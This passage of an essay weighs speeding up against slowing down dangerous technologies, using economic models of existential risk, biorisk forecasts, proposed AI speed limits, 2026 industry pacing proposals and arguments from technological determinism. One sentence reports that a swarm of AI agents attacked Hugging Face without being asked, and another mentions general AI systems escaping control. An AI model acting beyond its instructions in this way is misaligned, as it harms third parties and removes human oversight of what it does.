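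If the planner does nothing, risk rises with technology. The condition $\beta>\alpha$ means that a society could always lower its risk by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. This is an optimistic assumption about the world, and without it, the only way to escape the risk in the model is for consumption to fall to zero.

At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and extra consumption matters more to them than a small change in their odds of survival. Once technology passes a threshold, the planner starts to sacrifice consumption to reduce risk. How fast these sacrifices grow depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. At $\gamma=1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and satisfaction can never exceed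 a fixed limit. The planner then has less and less reason to choose more consumption over safety, and risk falls so quickly that humanity has a positive chance of surviving forever. At 1 or below, a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central value from macroeconomics.

In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology leapt ten years ahead today, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk. Expecting faster growth also makes the future worth more to people, so a planner who anticipates that growth tightens safety policy now.

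This also shows how speed compares with protection. A 65 per cent chance of survival corresponds to a total risk of 0.43, summed over all future years, and the leap removes 0.011 of it. Protective technology would do the same if it cut the risk of every future year by 2.6 per cent, which would take this year's risk from 0.1 per cent to a little over 0.097. Neither is easy, but the leap requires moving the whole world's technology forward by a decade.

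The fall in risk also requires people to give up a great deal of consumption. In the simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 per cent because a rising share of potential consumption goes to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million, roughly a millionth of world output, specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this understates the effort, since it omits regulation and measures that people take for other reasons.

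Some evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) lists a rising health share in both research and total spending, a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules, and more research into alternative energy. These trends are only correlated with rising wealth. Most health spending also benefits the person who pays for it, while protection against human extinction benefits everyone, including countries that contribute nothing, so a society can spend heavily on health but little on preventing extinction.

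The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 version for a different reason. According to *Summary*, an outline of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model made consumption the source of existential risk, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. If so, shifting resources away from consumption does not obviously help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their 2024 model, in which technology raises the risk directly, survives this criticism. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review of the original paper written with input from Trammell, found some common objections weak and others strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of the paper.

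The result also requires protection to speed up together with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Suppose the yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor, and that policies and tools arriving on their own schedule shrink this factor as $1/(1+t)^2$. If dangerous technology grows as the square root of $1+t$, the total risk is

$$\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{1/2}(1+t)^{-2}\,dt=2,$$

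and the chance of survival is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{3/2}$ instead, the integral is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Speeding up the dangerous technology alone has made a catastrophe certain. So the case for speed in this model already assumes that the order will be kept.

A reader in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested an alternative to either racing through the period of high risk or holding back growth to avoid it. People could lower the peak level of risk by spending a larger share on safety while growth continues as before. The reader thought most people concerned with existential risk were already doing this.

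Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts numbers on a similar idea for a company developing AI. In his scenario, which relies on other forecasters' judgements, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the company first uses its computing power for safety research and then follows the same path of development at the same pace, the risk falls to about 8 per cent, even with a fairly pessimistic figure for how productive that research is. The whole improvement comes from having the protective knowledge first. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and if it provides little, the delay mostly adds state risk.

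### When the danger lies in inventing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be black and destroy civilisation. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper asked whether faster growth, in this picture, only draws the same balls sooner. This danger is a step risk, which economists call transition risk.

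Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by $2^\zeta$ but halves the time needed to make the same progress, so it multiplies the total risk by $2^{\zeta-1}$. If $\zeta=1$, the risk from each invention doesn't depend on how many others are under way, and speed doesn't change the total. If $\zeta=2$, perhaps because hurried people make mistakes or inventions interact badly, doubling the speed doubles the total. If $\zeta=1/2$, it cuts the total by about 30 per cent.

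A planner who responds to danger can change these results. Faster progress raises the risk each year, so the planner buys more safety each year. Once the planner has started doing so, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as $\zeta$ is below $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 with the simulation's numbers. This high limit depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, costs the same whether two laboratories are working or ten, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the role of shared measures.

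Trammell and Aschenbrenner rewrote the paper again the following year. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they ask which rate of technological growth minimizes total risk, and conclude that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, slowing down reduces both income and safety. *Strategy* (2026), an essay on the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, quotes a passage saying that the safest rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, although it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this as support for going faster in general, but a safest rate above zero may still be lower than today's, and nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether it is.

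Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, had already studied the case in which the speed of progress has no effect on total risk. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, every new technology carries some chance of killing everyone, and society decides when to stop developing them. The total risk depends on how many technologies society develops before it stops.

His later paper *The AI Dilemma* examines how much existential risk would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay arguing for faster AI, acknowledges his conclusion that for people who care a lot about risk, even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction. A calculation with the utility function in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shows why. Suppose $\gamma=2$ and a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, which is their figure for the present. People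 already have 80 per cent of the greatest satisfaction that wealth could give them. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of each year by a quarter, so it is not worth a risk of extinction above 20 per cent. With $\gamma=3$ the limit is about 11 per cent.

Those limits apply to a choice between unlimited wealth now and today's income forever. Anyone who expects people to become rich eventually should accept much less risk, because caution would only delay that wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result for a danger that grows with consumption. When $\gamma$ is above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

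Jones found an important exception when AI helps people live longer, because the benefit and the loss are then both measured in years of life. Someone who cares only about their own remaining years, and who expects AI to double them, would accept any risk of death below 50 per cent. A longtermist would reject that risk, because it endangers the existence of all later generations to lengthen the lives of one.

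Order matters more than speed in Jones's setting, where the only remedies are to stop inventing or to have protection that makes the next invention less dangerous. His 2016 work also has a fuller model in which researchers choose between ordinary and safety technologies. As Clancy explains, growth in that model is worth less than safety and competes with it for the same researchers, but isn't harmful in itself.

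### What faster science is worth

Matt Clancy, an economist at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked whether donors do good by making science work better. They might fund training for programme managers, replications of important studies, or experiments on how agencies award grants. If these efforts succeed, people will be healthier and richer sooner, but someone may also learn sooner how to build a deadly virus.

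Clancy first estimates how much science adds to income and health over the long run. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

On the harms, he assumes that biology will eventually advance enough for terrorists to design viruses deadlier than any in nature. The yearly risk then jumps and stays higher. He too calls this period the time of perils, but he means only biological dangers. Faster science makes the period start earlier. If there is no chance that civilisation ends, the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 per cent a year to the death rate. That is a very high threshold, equal to 12 million extra deaths a year in a population of eight billion.

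To see whether the danger could be that large, he used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 170 people, about half of them "superforecasters" with good records in predicting short-term events and half of them experts in the relevant fields. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with their own kind, then argued with the other group, and could revise their numbers at each stage. These are their final median forecasts of the chance that a pathogen kills more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years:

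| Pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The experts' figures imply a risk from engineered pathogens of about 0.36 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050. If each such pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, the yearly death rate would rise by 0.036 percentage points, a quarter of the increase that would cancel the benefits of science. The superforecasters' figures imply an increase less than a fifth as large. Clancy's own, more careful estimates are also well below the break-even rate.

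The possibility of extinction changes the result. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model that uses the experts' numbers, faster science is a mistake for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' numbers, only someone who puts a very high value on the future should object. If the threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it rises to around 14,000 years. Cowen, who expects a future of 600 or 700 years, would then have no reason to object, but a longtermist who expects even a million years would. Choosing between the two groups of forecasters may therefore settle the question for most people but not for those who worry most about existential risk.

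Those people can still argue for speed if science also ends the time of perils. Clancy considers this possibility, and the tournament offers some support for it. On the experts' figures, the risk from engineered pathogens falls from 0.36 per cent a year before 2050 to about 0.05 per cent afterwards, though on the superforecasters' figures it barely falls. If better vaccines and detection cause the drop the experts expect, faster science could shorten the dangerous period, not just start it sooner.

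The donor's grants also would not speed up everything equally. Clancy notes that AI companies work largely outside the academic system, while universities still make most of the fundamental advances in the life sciences. He imagines a case in which AI would eventually supply the defence against engineered viruses. Better-run universities would then make the viruses possible sooner but would not speed up the defence, and many people would die who could have been saved. A policy meant to speed up progress overall would have lengthened the gap between the dangerous technology and the protective one.

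Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' view. He concludes that science policy should include efforts to reduce risk, but he doesn't want to slow science down. For instance, a donor who funds faster progress in biology could also fund wastewater monitoring.

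## The argument for slowing dangerous fields

Donors can pay for protection without slowing the dangerous field, as Clancy suggests, but money barely speeds up some kinds of protection. A bill has to get through a legislature, an inspectorate has to train its staff, and negotiators have to wait until enough governments want a treaty. People who want to slow dangerous fields think much of protection is like this, and that a fast field will advance faster than protection can, however much donors spend.

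### Protection that takes calendar years

Slowing dangerous research can allow a defence to be ready in time, even if the defence arrives no sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's pace any competent laboratory will be able to design a deadly virus ten years from now. The best defence is a rule requiring companies to screen DNA orders, but passing the law, training inspectors and getting other countries to agree will take twelve years, so the rule will come two years too late. If the dangerous research ran at three-quarters of its current speed, it would take thirteen years and four months, and screening would start sixteen months before laboratories could design the virus.

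The argument for order assumed that preparation keeps pace with invention. If preparation instead depends on how many years pass, overall speed matters again. Slowing all technology by a quarter would have had the same effect in this case, without changing the order of inventions. This is "slower" in one of Aird's three senses, that a technology arrives later.

Let $T$ be the number of years until the dangerous technology arrives, $R(T)$ the step risk it then carries, and $s$ the yearly state risk from everything else. The total is roughly

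$$R(T)+sT,$$

so one more year of delay helps as long as $-R'(T)>s$, meaning that a year of preparation removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. In the earlier invented example, protection cut the step risk from 10 to 4 per cent and the state risk was 0.01 per cent a year. If that protection builds up evenly over twelve years, each year removes half a percentage point, fifty times what it adds. After the twelfth year, further delay only adds risk.

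The case for delay therefore depends on how much of the preparation takes a fixed amount of time, however fast the technology advances. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions faced with AI to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thought a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades. He proposed speeding up the preparation by having companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release unfinished products. Where that works, there is less need to slow the field. Safety research can also speed up along with AI, since researchers need capable systems to experiment on.

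### Grace's case for considering restraint

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) why people who feared that AI might kill everyone had put so little thought into building it more slowly. Her examples of slowing down included cutting general funding, moving people and money from riskier work to safer work, and halting a category of research until its builders can show that it is safe. Moving resources to safer work is differential progress, but the other measures would be worth taking even if the resources they freed went unused.

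Grace collected many reasons people give for dismissing the idea of slowing dangerous fields. One was that slowing a valuable technology would be extreme and futile. She replied that people do it all the time, as with human cloning and nuclear energy. Another was that huge efforts might delay a technology by only a couple of years. She pointed out that each year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of them well. Governments and public opinion can also change within a year, which may lead to further delay. The strength of this reply depends on how well people use the time, which Grace did not try to measure.

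Others worried that regulators know too little about AI to write good rules. Grace answered that speeding up one part of a field requires understanding it, but slowing things down does not, since clumsy rules do that every day. That is plausible, but clumsy rules may also slow safety research, which would prevent some of the preparation that the delay was meant to allow.

She also rejected the assumption that coordination requires a world government or a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People often act alike because they have the same information, or because their neighbours would disapprove if they didn't. If AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, each country has its own reasons to restrain it, and countries could pass similar laws independently.

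Grace guessed that some attempt to slow AI in the near term would be good, but she said she could go either way and mainly wanted people to think about it.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Delay can also help people find out whether a technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that learns about its technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. A drug company that treats a million patients instead of a thousand will discover rarer side effects, but a side effect that takes five years to appear stays hidden for five years however many people take the drug. In the model, scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting postpones the benefits.

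The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. Society's payoff $v$ rises with the level of the technology if it is good and falls if it is bad. The firm's payoff is $g(v)$, where $g$ is increasing and convex with $g(0)=0$. Compared with society, the firm gains more from success or suffers less from harm, so it is too eager to develop the technology. The regulator can't be sure what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

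Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information. This gives a series of ceilings $\bar\ell_1\le\bar\ell_2\le\dots$, and the charge $\phi_t$ on a firm at level $\ell_t$ is

$$\phi_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\ell_t\le\bar\ell_t\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

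The firm can do as it likes as long as it doesn't exceed the ceiling. The limit is adaptive because the ceilings depend on what the regulator learns. They can rise faster after reassuring results and stay where they are after alarming ones.

To prove that no rule offers a better guarantee, Koh and Sanguanmoo start with a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator can't improve on its own preferred path when facing that firm, so no rule can guarantee more than that path gives. The two researchers then show that the speed limit never gives less on average. A firm that stays below the ceiling has learned something worrying or wants to see more before it commits. Since the firm is more eager than society, anything that holds it back is a good reason for society to hold back too. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule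 with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model protection by letting a bad technology turn good at a rate $\lambda(l,t)$, as laws take effect or safety research succeeds. They assume that harm is no easier to repair at a higher level $l$, and usually harder. If, for illustration, the chance of repair is 10 per cent a year at a low level and 2 per cent at a high one, five years at the low level give a 41 per cent chance of removing the danger, against 10 per cent at the high level. Waiting is then worthwhile even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. They say the speed limit remains the best rule in this setting.

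Their result concerns the form of a good rule, and the right ceiling could still be above today's speed. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. The model also has only one firm, so it can't show what happens if a rival escapes the rule.

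### The attempt to pace AI

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that it had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not call for a pause. The government had already shown that it could delay a product. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had postponed the full release of another after officials examined it.

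In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

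Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying AI's dangers on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This conflicts with Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption about repair. If safety researchers need powerful models to work on, the chance of a repair is low at first and rises with the level, at least for a while. In that case, a late delay does more good than an early one. Lawmakers don't need powerful models in the same way, so an early delay could still have helped them.

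Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump refused. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's reason, "whoever wins AI wins", and an accusation in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that the proposal was meant to hold China back.

Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, have had access to Anthropic's new models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. At the end of November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January to improve safety and security. The delay is at least six weeks. Anthropic also began testing a rule against using a new leading model for research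 into more capable models for the first 14 days after training. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a law that initially sets this wait at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend it.

A fixed wait slows automated research proportionally more as the research gets faster. Suppose each model takes 120 days to build and its makers need the previous model's help from the start. A 90-day wait then lengthens the cycle by 75 per cent, from 120 to 210 days. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait quadruples the cycle, from 30 to 120 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen these cycles by about 12 and 47 per cent.

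Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language account of both proposals, notes that they did not specify the government's role or any penalty for breaking the limit. It also reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, sees no need for the industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing leading models during the autumn, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

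Governments have done less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed both a White House accord that recommends measures like embedded evaluators and an American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits the speed of development. A law may have a better chance in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go much further and outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

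So far, one company has delayed one training run by a few weeks and begun a trial of a two-week wait. That is too little to test whether people are better prepared for a technology when its field moves more slowly.

### If rivals do not slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, but believe that no company can risk slowing down alone. If only the careful developers slowed down, the careless ones would take the lead. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if none raced.

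Grace tested this with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building a weapon costs one. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. That is an ordinary arms race, and building is always the better choice. She then added a chance $p$ that any building destroys everything both players own. Building alone now yields $9-20p$ on average, while holding back together yields zero. If the other side is building anyway, joining in yields $-1-10p$ and holding back yields $-10$. The best choice is therefore:

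| Chance of destruction | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace worked out the case of a 50 per cent risk, where each player wants to do whatever the other does. She stressed that the numbers are made up and that human extinction is far worse than losing ten times the cost of research. If destruction means losing 1,000 units instead of ten, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back whenever the risk is above about 0.9 per cent. But a player whose rival is building should still build at any risk up to 90 per cent, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. Higher stakes therefore make an agreement much easier to keep, but give neither player a reason to stop alone.

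Her more detailed model weakens even that last conclusion. Two developers divide their effort between safety and capability, and some of each one's safety work also protects the other. In one case, the rival puts everything into capability, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and full investment in safety reduces a developer's chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero. Investing everything in safety is still best if half of the benefit reaches the rival, because the rival then wins with some protection, which is better than the developer winning without any. Grace found the results sensitive to the numbers, and this case depends on the rival using the safety work.

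A developer that slows down alone can delay a technology only by the length of its lead. If it is eight months ahead and its rival keeps going at the same speed, the delay is at most eight months, because the rival will then get there first. The rival may also slow down somewhat if it has been copying the leader. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

He nonetheless calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would protect the American lead with export controls on chips while the leaders slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows and doubts that China would push far beyond the frontier after reaching it. He also complains that Amodei has never said whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party.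 The concern that rivals would get ahead is a strong objection to a long delay by one company or country, but not to a delay that all of them observe.

Companies in the same country can't simply agree to slow down together, because competition law may treat the agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law requiring every domestic company to slow down would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't bind foreign rivals.

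### Unused computing power

Pausing AI training delays larger models but can make their arrival more abrupt, because chip factories keep running in the meantime. Suppose cheaper chips and growing budgets let the largest training run become four times as large each year. If everyone stops training for two years, a company can then go straight to a run sixteen times as large as the last one. Without the pause, developers would have trained an intermediate model first and perhaps learned from its faults. The extra time to prepare may not make up for losing that warning.

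Grace took a related argument seriously. If the resources for AI grow at their own rate, pushing ahead now uses them as they become available and gives people more time with models that are advanced enough to learn from but not yet catastrophic. She thought it could go either way.

A speed limit causes less of a jump than a halt. If the largest run may only double each year, the sixteenfold increase takes four years and passes through every stage. But the unused power still accumulates. After four years, companies could afford runs 256 times as large as at the start, which is sixteen times what the limit allows. If the limit then collapsed, they could make that jump all at once. Such a limit is therefore safest if people can keep it in place for as long as the danger lasts.

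Slowing the growth of computing power as well would reduce the problem, and Grace listed controls on chip production and trade among her options. Growth might slow somewhat without controls, since companies that expect to train fewer models will order fewer chips, but a sudden or brief halt would have little effect on orders. Methods can also keep improving during a delay. Anthropic's smaller research projects have continued while the big training run waits, which will make up some of the lost time.

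### The cost to people who are waiting

If a technology is delayed, some people will die whom it would have saved. Grace's own list of restrained technologies includes a vaccine against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of it from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Grace recognised the same hope among her friends, since a later arrival might be fine for future generations but their own could die just before it.

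Grace doubted that people have to choose between medicine and caution. Developers could build narrow systems for medical research while holding back general ones that might escape control. Medicine would then lose less from delay, though how much less depends on whether narrow systems are nearly as useful to it as general ones. She acknowledged that others disagree with her.

Delay can also save people who are alive now, because they would die in a catastrophe too. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of a population of eight billion. Even if the new technology would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost, on average, if the delay reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the technology would prevent half of them, the threshold is 0.375 points. The half a point a year in the earlier example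 exceeds the second threshold but not the first. A longtermist would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction in risk.

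## The argument that the order cannot be chosen

Technological determinists think that nobody's choices much affect the order in which technologies arrive. In their view, existing inventions determine which ones are possible next, and somebody makes each new invention soon after it becomes possible. If so, a donor who tries to speed up a vaccine and a government that tries to slow research on viruses are both wrong to assume they can change when one technology arrives relative to another.

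Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this view to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people decide now, and they compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to work there. This gives them an interest in the conclusion, but much of their evidence is far older than the company.

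### Inventions that several people made at once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

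The sociologist Robert Merton went further and hypothesized that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining (quoted in University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Part of his evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Merton (1963) also observed that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all been noticing multiple discoveries for a century and a half.

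Later surveys also found that important inventions often have more than one independent inventor. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley reports that almost all of the hundreds of significant technologies researchers have studied were invented independently by two or more teams, and that many of the exceptions were accidents. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and found multiple invention to be very common.

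The determinist can build a strong argument on this. If each invention appears within a few years of its prerequisites, the dates of the prerequisites more or less fix the date of the invention. The prerequisites are inventions too, so the same reasoning applies to them and to their own prerequisites. In a recent example, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

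They add that people cannot hold back a technology that brings a quick and overwhelming advantage. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many states built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

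### Arrival, date and order

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year $t_D$ and the protection against it in year $t_P$. The gap between them is

$$g=t_D-t_P.$$

A determinist might claim only that both technologies will arrive some day, as the technological completion conjecture implies. That claim doesn't limit $g$. Or they might claim that $t_D$ is fixed because armies and companies want the dangerous technology so badly, but people could still change $g$ by moving $t_P$. Differential progress is impossible only if $g$ itself is fixed, either because neither date can move or because whatever moves one date moves the other by the same amount.

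Much of the historical evidence concerns whether a technology arrives rather than when, and independent discoveries can be far apart in time. Cavendish had found a version of Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published his rediscovery in 1827, 46 years later. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies after more than 10,000 years apart, and that separate civilisations each invented writing. But writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it did in Mesoamerica.

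Simultaneous invention is better evidence about dates. If Alexander Graham Bell had died in 1875, Elisha Gray would probably have patented the telephone at about the same time, since their lawyers filed papers on the same day. This shows that one inventor could replace another while many people wanted telephones, but not what would have happened if demand had been weaker. A law or a subsidy can change the incentives of all inventors at once, whereas Bell's death would have removed only one of them.

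Inventions can also appear long after they become possible. Potter gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, in an extract on the blog (Roughly) Daily. The science and technology behind it had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Matthijs Maas lists longer delays in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. In England, investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

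Prerequisites do fix the order of some technologies. Nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses. But Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism* that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. He accepts that defences against cyberattacks had to wait for computer networks, but sees no reason why they had to wait for the attacks.

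Prerequisites can leave many possible orders open. Suppose a dangerous virus and the protection against it each require three inventions, made one after another, and the two sets of inventions don't overlap or depend on each other. The six inventions can occur in 20 orders, and the protection is finished first in ten of them. If the last step in the protection needs a sample of the virus, the protection can't be finished first. A vaccine for one particular strain may need such a sample, but sensors and protective gear do not.

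Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about order. A barrier that delays one technology by ten years but not another changes the gap between them by ten years and may reverse their order. To defend the claim, they would have to show that delays are always too short to matter or affect all technologies equally, and their examples show neither.

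### How long the world would wait for someone else

Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out inventions that only one person made, so they can't show how common simultaneous invention is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that start from a whole population of ideas.

In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 per cent said it had happened with their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, which lets researchers see when two teams have been working on the same thing. This happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins. The figure is far lower for American patents, at about 0.02 per cent, because the patent office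 issued 1,329 decisions on competing claims to an invention between 1998 and 2014, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is $p$ each year, the chance that nobody has made it after $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 2.5 per cent, an abandoned idea has a 60 per cent chance of still being undiscovered after 20 years. Clancy warns that $p$ may not stay constant, since an idea may become easier to find as knowledge builds up around it, or harder as people move on to other subjects.

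Important ideas attract more competitors. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions to the database as the median group. If $p$ is 10 per cent for an important discovery, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main course of science and technology is robust, but that the smaller developments could easily have been different.

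Even for technologies in the trunk, Clancy's figures fit the determinist's claim about arrival much better than the claim about order. If the chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent a year, the average wait for another discoverer is ten years. A delay that long would turn a vaccine's five-year lead over a virus into a five-year lag.

The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody recognises in advance. Many people usually work on commercial and military technologies. Few may work on protection against a danger that hasn't appeared yet, and when that protection is developed should then depend more on what those few people do.

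Whole research communities have gone in different directions when isolated from each other. After the First World War broke out, papers by scientists on one side cited the other side's work 85 per cent less, relative to its share of citations before the war. The titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike each year until the war ended. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed some fields that Americans barely worked on. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody in America could help him with, then found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. These divergences show that the direction of research can vary, but they don't show that anyone can choose it, because nobody planned them.

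### Paying for a different direction

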